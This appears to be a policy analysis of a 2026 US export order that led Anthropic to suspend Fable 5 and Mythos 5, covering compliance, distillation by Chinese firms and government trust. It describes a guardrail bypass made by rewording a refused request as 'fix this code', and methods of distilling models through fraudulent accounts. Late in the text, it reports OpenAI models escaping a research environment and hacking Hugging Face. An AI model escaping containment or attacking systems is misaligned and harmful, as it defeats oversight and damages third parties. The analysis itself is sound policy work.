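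The list has concentrated on industries such as chips, displays and shipbuilding. SK hynix would have to check it before sharing advanced memory-chip processes with a foreign partner, but the developer of a general-purpose language model might not find an entry that covers its technology. If Seoul added frontier models, state funding would become important. SK Telecom, which leads one of the teams the government chose in 2025 to develop a national AI model with public support, could then need approval to give a foreign partner the kind of know-how that Washington does not want Anthropic to share with SK Telecom.

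### The EU's dual-use rules

The European Union has a common list of dual-use items, but national authorities decide on licences. The 2021 dual-use regulation treats sending software or technology outside the EU as an export, including making it available electronically to someone abroad. A French developer that let a Korean customer download its model's weights would therefore be exporting them. It is less clear that a chat window makes the software "available", since the customer can use the model but doesn't get a copy. The EU has no general equivalent of the deemed export, so a foreign engineer in Paris can usually work on controlled technology without a licence.

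The common list covers some technology for intrusion software but has no entry for general-purpose AI models. National authorities can still require a licence for an unlisted item by telling the exporter, much as an American is-informed letter does, that the item may be intended for certain uses. These include weapons of mass destruction and, in a country under an arms embargo, military purposes. Separate provisions cover surveillance tools that a buyer may use for repression. The list generally excludes public-domain software and technology, which helps European developers that publish their weights.

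An EU member state can impose its own export controls on unlisted items for reasons of public security. The Netherlands did this in 2023 for advanced chipmaking machines, a measure that mainly affected one Dutch company, ASML. France could try the same with a French AI model, but it would have to give the European Commission and the other member states its reasons, and the Commission would publish the measure.

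## How does an AI company carry out a ban on foreign users?

A provider can block users in a country with information it already has. Each request comes from an internet address that usually indicates a country, and each paid account has a payment card and a billing address. Some users hide their location by routing their traffic through another country with a virtual private network (VPN), but blocking known VPN addresses and foreign cards stops many of them. Anthropic was keeping out users in adversary countries before June 12, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

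None of this information shows whether someone is a US citizen, a green card holder or a protected refugee. A German tourist in Chicago can share an internet address with his American host, while an American student in Berlin may have a German internet address and a German payment card. The June 12 letter covered both exports abroad and releases to foreign persons, so location and legal status both mattered. If using a hosted model counts as an export, Anthropic could serve only people who were inside the United States and were not foreign persons. That would exclude the American student in Berlin, although most reports described the order as a ban on foreign nationals.

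### One request through a cloud reseller

Suppose a Canadian developer on a temporary work visa works for an American company in Seattle. Her employer buys access to Fable 5 from a cloud company that resells it, and she asks her coding tool to find a bug.

The coding tool identifies her by her login, which does not show her citizenship. Her employer's personnel department knows that she is on a visa, because US employers must check that new staff have the right to work, but the tool does not normally use those records. The employer's software adds a key that identifies the company and sends the request to the reseller. From then on, the request looks the same as one from an American colleague.

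The reseller knows the employer's name, billing address and server locations, all of them American. Anthropic may see only a customer number or the reseller's total usage, depending on how the reseller hosts the model. The model's answer goes back to Seattle, but under Commerce's interpretation Anthropic has made an export to Canada. Anthropic received the letter, although it knows less about the user than any other company involved.

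Anthropic would also be the most obvious company to penalise, since Commerce can impose civil fines for violations that are not wilful. But ECRA prohibits causing or aiding a violation, and the FedEx ruling made clear that Commerce can penalise a company that does so unknowingly. A reseller that forwards requests without inspecting them is in much the same position as a courier. The employer would find it harder to plead ignorance, because it has the developer's records. Criminal penalties require wilfulness, so they mainly threaten a company that knew about the developer's status and let her continue.

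Developers and officials disagree about who should be responsible for compliance. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that many developers want compliance duties to focus on users and downstream access, because the technology stays in the United States. A user's employer is certainly better placed than the model developer to check the user's status. But if the government relied on employers for this, it would have to supervise thousands of companies instead of a few model developers.

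To prove it had complied, Anthropic would need a record of which model answered each request and when, where the user was, and what evidence showed that the user was not a foreign person. The employer has the evidence of the user's status, the reseller has the account details, and Anthropic or the reseller has the log of the model's use. One workaround is for the employer to certify its eligible staff and attach a tag to each of their requests. Anthropic could then show BIS the tags, though it might still be liable if one were false.

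A company would have to keep such records for years, since the EAR generally require exporters to keep records for five. By comparison, Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, mainly to investigate guardrail bypasses, and said that even this carried "real costs" with customers. A compliance record could omit the text of requests, but it would still show who used the model and when.

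The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its guide for affected companies, that internal tools and autonomous agents can also send data to a restricted model. Some software automatically adopts a provider's latest model, so a company could be using Fable 5 without anyone having chosen it. The firm therefore recommends checking model names, aliases and fallback settings as well as user accounts. Even with a complete inventory, some cases would remain unclear, such as whether a foreign person has used the model if the Canadian developer starts an agent and only her American manager reads the results.

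### Foreign researchers, testers and security staff

The letter also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios reported that many of the company's foreign-born workers needed access to the models, but not everyone born abroad counts as a foreign person. After the order, a rumour spread that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher at Anthropic, could not use its models. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* points out that he has a green card, which exempted him.

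The number of employees affected is not public. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 219 people approved for H-1B visas, which are temporary visas for skilled workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. This is only a rough guide, because some of them may have left or received green cards, and other foreign employees have different visas or work abroad.

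Under the ordinary deemed-export rule, the effect on these employees would depend on their jobs. A researcher who trains the model works with its source code and unpublished methods, and a security engineer may be able to reach the weights on the company's servers. Both could need licences if BIS controlled that technology for their countries. A tester who only asks the model questions probably would not need one, because using a model does not reveal how it works. Commerce apparently meant the June 12 letter to cover the tester too.

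This was awkward for Anthropic, which was under pressure to fix a weakness in its safeguards. In the month before the launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. Any foreign persons among these staff could presumably still help build the new classifier, a separate AI system, but they could not test it on Fable 5 without a licence.

Chip companies have dealt with deemed exports for decades. They identify which of their technologies BIS controls, apply for a licence for each foreign engineer who needs one, and keep that engineer away from everything the licence does not cover. Many also have a written technology control plan that sets out who may open which files and enter which rooms. An AI company could do the same for weights and training code, since it already has security reasons to limit access to them.

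The chip industry's approach is less useful for a model that people throughout the company use every day. A chip engineer who is waiting for a licence can often work on an uncontrolled project, but at an AI company almost every project may involve the model. Chip licensing also depends on an engineer's nationality, so a French engineer may not need a licence that a Chinese colleague needs, whereas the June letter did not distinguish between foreign nationalities.

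BIS has also tried to spare chip companies some of this disruption. When it restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, it exempted deemed exports from the main new licence requirement. In 2024, it issued a general licence that let existing foreign employees keep working with certain newly controlled chip technology. A similar exemption in the June 12 letter would have let Anthropic's foreign staff keep working while officials examined the risk from customers.

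Individual licences would also give the government more power over a company it distrusts. According to Rahman, Anthropic warned investors in an October 2026 securities filing that its public positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". If each foreign researcher needed an export licence as well as a visa, officials could delay or refuse either.

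### Why Anthropic switched the models off for everyone

An Anthropic source told Axios that the 90-minute ultimatum came in a phone call at 1 p.m. on June 12, more than four hours before the letter. Anthropic cut off all users within five hours of receiving the letter.

Instead of shutting the models down, Anthropic could have limited them to American internet addresses, but this would have let in foreigners in the United States, such as a tourist in Chicago or a Canadian developer in Seattle. It could have asked users to declare their status, but some would have lied or misunderstood the question. It is hard to see what besides a shutdown would have worked for Fable 5 that evening. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* likewise calls the shutdown the only practical way to comply.

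Mythos 5 was different because Anthropic knew every organisation that had it. In the following days, it might have restored access for partners that could prove they had excluded their foreign staff. No such arrangement was reported before June 26. Reddie mentions that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose, and cutting off Americans made the order harder for the government to maintain. But the threat of criminal penalties is enough to explain the decision on the first night. Anthropic may also have thought negotiating an end to the order would be quicker than building a system to comply with it.

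Security teams lost a tool they were using to find flaws before attackers did. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said the halt would cut short an early period of experimentation. She also warned that a nationality ban could "fracture teams" and push people towards less transparent workarounds. For example, if a foreign engineer borrowed a colleague's login, the company's records would wrongly show that it had complied.

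For many other customers, the loss was less serious because Anthropic's older models still worked. But a company that had built a product around Fable 5 had to change and retest that product at short notice. Customers who bought access through resellers may have waited longer for the model, because Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on July 1 but promised only to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds "as quickly as possible".

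### The trusted-partner exemption

Lutnick's letter of June 26 made compliance much easier by approving organisations instead of individuals. The exemption for Mythos 5 covered the foreign employees of the more than 100 listed US organisations, so Anthropic only had to match its accounts to the list and did not need to check each user's nationality.

The Canadian developer could use Mythos 5 if her employer was on the list. The exemption covered exports as well as deemed exports, so she could apparently use it from Toronto too. Reporters quoted no passage mentioning contractors, foreign subsidiaries or the partners' own customers, so a listed security firm would have been unwise to build Mythos 5 into a product for clients abroad.

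The list left out many of the roughly 200 organisations that had used Mythos before. Anthropic described the approved group as "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Lutnick could change the list at any time, so even an approved partner could not safely depend on the model.

The exemption left out Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, so a French engineer at Anthropic could now use Mythos 5 but still needed a licence for Fable 5. This odd result lasted only until June 30.

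### What lawyers told companies to build

The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider controls based on users' nationality, and to map which staff, business units and countries had access to the models. Steptoe, another law firm, thought global companies might eventually have to decide which tools staff could use based on their citizenship rather than their role.

Verifying members of the public would link a passport or similar document to their conversations with an AI model, which many people use for private matters. A breach could expose both. An outside verification service could reduce this risk by telling the provider only whether a user was eligible. It would still need more than a passport, because a foreign passport does not show whether its holder has a green card. Verification would also be expensive for a large service. Even at an assumed one dollar per check,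 verifying 200 million people would cost $200 million.

Employers already have information about their staff's status, but US law restricts how they can use the forms that confirm a new employee's right to work. It also generally forbids employers from discriminating in hiring against green card holders and refugees, unless another law requires it. In 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle government claims that it had combined these employment checks with its export checks and demanded unnecessary documents from green card holders. An employer that barred everyone without a US passport would exclude people whom export law treats like citizens.

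A developer also has to check who owns each customer and whether that customer passes the model on to others. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check whether their suppliers could keep sending requests to a suspended model. Resellers may object to revealing their customers, for confidentiality and because the developer could try to sell to those customers directly. Reddie objects more broadly that such duties turn private firms into gatekeepers, although their commercial interests may conflict with national security.

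Spencer Fane noted that AI contracts often offer credits for a short outage and a right to terminate after a long one, but an 18-day suspension fell between the two. The firm recommended terms that reduce the customer's fees, require the supplier to help it move to another model, and eventually let it end the contract. It also suggested that suppliers promise to tell customers promptly about any pending or threatened export order.

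Advance notice would help if a dispute lasted weeks, but not much if the supplier had only 90 minutes to act. A supplier might be reluctant to disclose a confidential threat while it was still trying to talk officials out of it. A supplier that agrees to compensate customers for a shutdown will probably charge more, so customers would still bear some of the cost. Small customers, who usually have to accept standard terms, may not get these protections.

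A fallback model is the most direct way to keep a service running, but it has to be ready before the shutdown. Greenberg Traurig warned that even a move to an older Anthropic model might require a company to review its data-handling rules, promises to customers and testing. A fallback from a different supplier protects against an order aimed at one developer, but it means paying for two integrations and giving a second company access to sensitive data. An open-weight model on the company's own servers avoids sharing that data, and no supplier can switch it off remotely, but the company has to pay for the hardware and monitor for misuse itself.

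## Do these restrictions keep AI capabilities from China?

Checking every user's nationality is worth the trouble only if it keeps something valuable from China. The case for cutting off a partner such as SK Telecom depends on three claims: the partner has access to the model, someone in China uses or copies the model through the partner, and China gains an ability it could not get elsewhere. If any of these is false, cutting off the partner keeps no capability from China, even if the partner's ties to China are real.

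SK Telecom had access to Mythos. Anonymous reports say a China-linked group reached the model, but there is no other public evidence that anyone in China used it through a partner. Anthropic and the US government say that Chinese developers have copied American models on a huge scale, but mainly through fake accounts and resellers. What China would gain depends on whether the model is Mythos 5 or Fable 5.

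### How distillation works

A developer that wants to distil a rival's model sends it a large number of prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model on the prompts and answers. Each training step slightly adjusts the weights of the developer's model so that it becomes more likely to produce the rival's answer. With enough examples, it starts to answer new prompts in a similar way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

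A developer distilling its own model can also copy the probability the model gave to every possible next word, which is more informative than the chosen word alone. A customer with hosted access usually sees only the finished text and so needs more examples. Anthropic says DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, also had Claude grade responses against set criteria. A developer can use such grades for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. DeepSeek also prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives the copying model examples of how to work through a problem.

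Distillation does not transfer the original model's weights or its engineers' know-how. The copier still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it on. The copier also cannot collect answers that the original refuses to give, and Fable 5's classifiers block most requests that look like help with an attack. A model distilled from Fable 5 would therefore gain a lot of programming skill but much less skill at writing exploits, unless the copier had a good way around the classifiers. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so a Glasswing partner's account would be a better source of answers about exploits, which is a good reason to care who the partners are.

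The classifiers do not fully solve the problem, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at finding software flaws too. The head of an AI security company said in CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that copying a model's behaviour also copies its ability to analyse software weaknesses. Anthropic says the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

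### The allegations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

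In June, while Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce group. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a letter Reuters saw, called the campaign the largest known attack of its kind on the company. CyberScoop reports 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts over six weeks. That averages about 27 exchanges per account per day, which an ordinary programmer could easily reach, so a simple usage limit per account would not have stopped the campaign.

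By September the numbers had risen again. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a digest of a Hacker News article, reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, which targeted the reasoning of two Opus models. Some developers also bought transcripts of other people's Claude conversations from resellers. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) describes another method, in which Chinese developers passed their own customers' prompts to Claude and presented the answers as their models' work. This exposed sensitive military and government data, so information also flowed to an American company.

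In July, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot on X of distilling Fable 5 to develop its new model, Kimi K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection, but he did not explain how the government knew this, according to CyberScoop. He also defended open-weight models and ordinary distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that this distinction could let the government act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting the open models that American businesses use.

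On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies, called distillation the "critical core" of those companies' model development, and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. The advisory specifies which models each company copied, but some of its dates conflict with the models' release dates. According to the advisory, DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 from models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

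The dates also limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. Moonshot released K3 on July 16, about two weeks after Fable 5 came back, so it had less than three weeks of possible access, including the three days before the shutdown. MiniMax's quick change of target shows that a prepared company can collect a lot of data in that time, and Moonshot could have used the data in the last stages of training. But K3 is so large that Moonshot must have built most of it before Fable 5 was on sale. Copying older Claude models, which the agencies also allege, could have contributed more to K3.

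### How the Chinese side replied

Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop before publication. Alibaba had not responded to the state-run Global Times when the newspaper published Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the newspaper that distillation was a standard industry technique and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder".

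China's commerce ministry answered the accusation against Moonshot in a statement that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry said that the United States had no evidence or legal basis for the accusation, and pointed to the short interval between the American and Chinese releases. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET observes that the ministry rejected the charge while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries.

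The ministry has a point about American companies. The US start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its own model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). But Moonshot had published the weights of K2.5 for others to use, whereas Anthropic does not allow its products in China. The fake accounts make the Chinese campaigns different from ordinary distillation.

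Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that American developers have nevertheless preferred lobbying to lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. No court has therefore tested Anthropic's evidence, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusations. The accusations are more credible because OpenAI separately told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to an analysis in Just Security.

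Chinese developers likely copied Claude on a large scale, but it is much less certain how much this improved their models.

### Did anyone get in through a partner?

Anthropic says the Chinese developers bought access from commercial proxy services, which resell access to American models through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. The US agencies describe a similar grey market of "transfer stations", along with cloud providers and bulk subscriptions that teams of developers share.

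None of these accounts describes an approved foreign partner passing its access to China. The closest is Anthropic's remark that fraudsters often exploited its programmes for security researchers, start-ups and schools. A Glasswing member would also find it hard to copy a model unnoticed, because Anthropic knows who it is and could see the millions of requests coming from its accounts. A smaller leak is easier to imagine. With only dozens of requests, one employee could ask Mythos for flaws in a particular network and give the answers to a foreign intelligence service.

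Chinese users have also used Claude for military work without copying it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports that Claude coded 16 tools for suppressing air defences, aimed at Taiwan, and drafted specifications for a defence against torpedoes. But Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December and August, describes only one case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, which was a distillation case. The other cases involved older or smaller models.

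That is some evidence that the restricted models were not a major route for misuse, but it is limited because Anthropic can report only what it detected, few organisations had Mythos, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only about two months by the end of August. The military cases also show that models Commerce never restricted could provide useful help.

### Could China get the same ability elsewhere?

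The best-known argument against the June 12 order concerned what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5. Before the government imposed the controls, Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, to assess their paper. She describes the test in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code with flaws they had planted, and told Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to look for security problems in it. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then changed the request to "fix this code", which was the first step of the bypass.

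The same day it shut the models down, Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the paper showed, and without any bypass. On June 30, it reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one working exploit. Kimi K2.7 is Moonshot's, so a Chinese company already had a model that could do everything in the demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the claim mattered greatly to its business, but other researchers with the paper could repeat them.

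Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised an open letter in which more than 100 security professionals made a broader argument against the order. They accepted that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but wrote that they were "not uniquely good". According to DIGIT, many of the signatories used other models, including open-source ones, for the same work every day. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that they also argued the bypass only allowed the kind of code review that makes software safer.

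The government's assessment was the opposite. David Sacks accused Anthropic of putting "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", and Jeffrey Kessler of BIS cited a risk evaluation without describing its results. Officials had also seen Mythos find flaws in classified systems within hours. They could reasonably have feared that someone who had found a narrow bypass three days after the launch would soon find a wider one, and Anthropic expected that someone eventually would.

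The government is more convincing than its critics about Mythos 5, but less convincing about the bypass. Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model" undercuts the open letter. If so, a Chinese intelligence service with a partner's account would have gained something it could not get from GPT-5.5 or a Chinese model. This supports strict control over who may use Mythos 5, but not the withdrawal of Fable 5 over a bypass demonstration which much weaker models could reproduce.

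### How far behind are the Chinese models?

Moonshot's K3 is the best test of how long such an advantage lasts. In Moonshot's published benchmarks, K3 generally scored above GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 but below Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are two of the models that Anthropic said could reproduce Amazon's findings. About five weeks after the June 12 order, a Chinese developer was selling a model that generally outscored both. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Moonshot also promised to publish the weights by July 27.

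K3 was also cheaper, at $15 per million output tokens (word fragments) compared with $50 for Fable 5. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) put China's overall lag in July at a few months, down from as much as five years. Developers in both countries have released newer models since then, but the best Chinese open-weight models are still some months behind.

These comparisons are limited because developers choose which benchmarks to publish, and general scores do not measure how well a model breaks into networks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, warns that many people want to claim that Chinese open models are catching up, often for commercial or political reasons. Chinese models could be further behind in hacking than in general ability, particularly compared with Mythos 5.

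A lead of a few months can still be valuable, because a rival's comparable model will be less dangerous if defenders have already found and fixed the worst flaws. One official made a similar argument in June, saying that Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems. But the delay helps only if defenders can use it to fix flaws, and the June 12 order led Anthropic to withdraw one of their best tools.

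### Do export controls need a physical chokepoint?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that controls of this kind cannot work. In its view, export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, a place that goods must pass through or stay in and that inspectors can watch. Officials can record a machine's serial number, check the building where it is kept and visit later to confirm it is still there. A hosted model has no inventory or site to inspect. A user can open an account with an email address and hide their location with a VPN, and an American can ask the questions and forward the answers to a foreigner.

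R Street is right that nobody can track a model's answers once they leave the provider's servers. But export law has covered know-how for decades, and companies still restrict who receives it, even though engineers can carry it in their heads. Requiring controls to be impossible to evade would rule out most existing ones.

Access to a hosted model is also easier to cut off than access to most physical goods. Every request has to reach the provider's servers, so the provider can cut off a customer anywhere within hours. Anthropic did this to SK Telecom, and then to hundreds of millions of people in one evening. The US government cannot remotely switch off a machine tool that has already been exported.

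Nobody can take back model weights once they are leaked or published, so strict controls in advance make more sense for weights than for hosted access. But the June measures concerned hosted access, which does not give a partner the weights.

Access restrictions work well against a customer the provider can identify, but much less well against one hiding among 20,000 false accounts, as Anthropic's experience with proxies shows. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, is pessimistic about stopping this trade. Providers can probably make copying slower and more expensive, but are unlikely to end it.

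### What did defenders lose?

Security teams use the same ability as attackers, but to find flaws and repair them first. Anthropic's shutdown took both models away from the teams that had them, including Glasswing members in power, water and healthcare, but could not affect attackers using a different model. SC Media quotes a similar point, that policy binds defenders but not attackers. R Street quotes a researcher (apparently Moussouris, who signed the open letter) calling the order an "own goal".

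The signatories' claim that other models are nearly as good as Mythos 5 weakens this argument, because defenders could then switch to them and would have lost little in 18 days. If Mythos 5 is much better, defenders lost more, but so did any hostile user. The critics can still reply that the effects were unequal, because known defenders certainly lost access, while it is unclear whether any hostile user had it. Switching tools also takes time, and delays in fixing a flaw give attackers longer to find it.

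There are no public figures on how many repairs the shutdown delayed, so the size of the harm is unknown. Some of the harm lasted longer than the order, because the new classifier also interrupts routine debugging, which is part of defenders' work. Foreign partners waited longer than American ones to get Mythos 5 back. That can hurt Americans too, because companies everywhere use much of the same software, and when a Korean engineer reports a flaw, American users also get the fix.

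The order may also affect other companies' products. SecureWorld told security managers in *Mythos 5 Export Ban Signals New Rules for AI Vulnerability Tools* (2026) that the classification mattered more than the outage, because the government had treated automated flaw-finding as something to control like a weapon. Buyers of any such tool now have to consider whether they could suddenly lose access to it.

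### One partner, many customers or every foreigner?

Removing a single partner requires the least evidence because it affects one customer and is easy to reverse, and because Mythos is powerful enough that trusting the wrong partner could do serious harm. A credible suspicion about SK Telecom would have justified suspending its access while Anthropic checked how the carrier had used the model. Keeping the carrier out permanently should require more evidence, such as unexplained requests, a compromised account or intelligence about a particular employee. Officials have not said publicly that they had any of these.

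The distillation campaigns are the best-documented part of the case for restriction, and they are a reason to screen many customers because the people involved lied about who they were. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could produce. The agencies also want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see, because a campaign spread across several providers may look harmless to each one.

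The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, so that the data is less useful for training. This is riskier, because a hospital that a provider wrongly suspected could get worse security advice without knowing it. An open refusal would be safer for a tool that people use to find dangerous flaws.

Justifying a ban on every foreign person would take much stronger evidence. Officials would have to show that they could not separate hostile users from other foreigners, that hostile users could not pose as Americans, and that the model gave hostile users something they could not get elsewhere. The public evidence does not show this for either model. Anthropic knew who had access to Mythos 5. A company that can create 25,000 false accounts can also claim that their owners live in the United States. Weaker models could match what the bypass got out of Fable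 5.

The shutdown kept Moonshot from collecting data from Fable 5 for 18 days, but it did so because Anthropic also switched the model off for Americans, which the government had not ordered. A ban that applied only to foreigners would have excluded the French engineer who gave her real nationality, but would probably have missed many of the accounts Moonshot was allegedly using.

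## How have such orders affected trust in government, and what rules could replace them?

Officials who restrict an AI model depend on its developer for much of what they know about it, including who has accounts, what tests found and how people have got around its safeguards. In June 2026, the US government used things Anthropic had disclosed as grounds for acting against it, which gave other developers a reason to disclose less. The order also worried Anthropic's competitors, who could not tell whether they would be next, and foreign customers, who had seen the government cut off a service within hours.

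### What did openness cost Anthropic?

Anthropic told officials which organisations had Mythos, and the White House objected to one of them. Anthropic also told the public that the model was too dangerous for general release, and helped intelligence agencies test it on classified systems. When it launched Fable 5, the company admitted that probably no model could resist every guardrail bypass. After Amazon found a bypass, an administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known this could happen and had released the model anyway.

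Other developers could reasonably conclude that it is safer to disclose less about their partners and their models' hacking abilities. Outside testers may also decide to disclose less. Amazon reported a weakness in a product it resells, made by a developer it partly owns, and the product went offline. A company in that position might now tell only the developer. A competitor's researchers would have the opposite incentive, since reporting a weakness to the government could take a rival's product off the market.

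Officials blame Anthropic for the loss of trust. One told Axios that some in the administration had argued for giving the company a chance and now regretted it. A person close to the administration told Wired, as quoted in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, that the SK Telecom affair and Amazon's report together convinced the White House that it could not rely on Anthropic to safeguard its most advanced technology.

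If that is right, the government was reacting to late or incomplete disclosure. The 50 or so later Mythos partners may already have had access when officials learned of them, and Anthropic could have avoided that complaint by naming them earlier. Developers would then have a reason to give the government more information sooner. Officials also complained that Anthropic failed to "honor" the President's executive order on AI, but that complaint is weaker because the order was voluntary and the review it called for did not exist yet.

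The June 12 letter was about foreign military intelligence and mentioned neither the partner list nor the bypass. Other companies therefore cannot easily tell which of these lessons to draw, and developers will not learn from the letter to report their partners earlier.

OpenAI's behaviour in July is some evidence that companies have not stopped disclosing problems. On July 21, it announced that two of its most advanced models had escaped from a closed research environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). This was far more embarrassing than anything Anthropic had admitted in June. But Hugging Face had reported the break-in five days earlier, without knowing who was responsible, so OpenAI may have expected someone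 to trace the attack to its models. A near miss that no victim could discover would be a better test, but outsiders would never hear of it if the developer kept quiet.

Anthropic has also kept publishing reports on misuse, including its accusations about distillation. These mostly describe other people's wrongdoing, so they harm the company less than admitting its own failure would.

Aviation regulators faced the same problem with pilots and near misses. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July post from the Canary Institute, explains that people who promptly and voluntarily report a near miss almost always qualify for immunity from discipline. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer from penalties over a bypass that it reported within a few days, while still letting the government require a fix. The rule would cause little delay, and the reports could stay confidential. Its main drawback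 is that a careless developer might escape punishment by reporting quickly, so it would need an exception for recklessness, which is what officials accused Anthropic of.

### The House letter of June 18

The four House members who wrote to Lutnick wanted to know whether other developers could expect the same treatment. The Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) lists 12 questions and requests answers by June 26. The members asked whether the worrying capability was unique to one developer or model, or also present in models that remained in public use, including open-weight ones. They also asked whether Commerce had evaluated every model against the same standard, and whether it had sent or planned to send similar letters to other companies.

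The members asked when Commerce officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, how long they waited before issuing the order, and whether they gave the company the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted, and who would decide. They offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary, so secrecy alone was not a good reason to leave the questions unanswered.

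Commerce does not appear to have published a reply. On the day of the deadline, Lutnick instead allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, came closest to answering at the July 14 hearing. He addressed some of the questions about process, saying that Commerce's AI testing centre assesses models and that the letter needed no interagency review, but he did not explain why only Anthropic had received such a letter.

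Kessler said that the restrictions were a step towards objective standards for the whole government. Asked whether there would be public rules for the industry, he replied, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). But at the same hearing, he told a Republican member that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security" (S&P Global, 2026).

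BIS had not added anyone to its Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that S&P Global cites. The gap may be due more to trade talks with China than to a preference for secrecy, but it still supports the complaint that the government was making policy through private letters instead of public listings.

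### Was Anthropic treated differently?

The government ordered Anthropic to restrict its models but only asked OpenAI to limit a release. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company. The incident led to new bills in Congress, but reporters mentioned no export order. The two companies' cases differ, however. OpenAI's models escaped during internal research, so requiring a licence for foreign customers would have been an odd remedy. Mythos 5 was also, by Anthropic's own account, the best model at finding and exploiting software flaws, which could justify stricter treatment.

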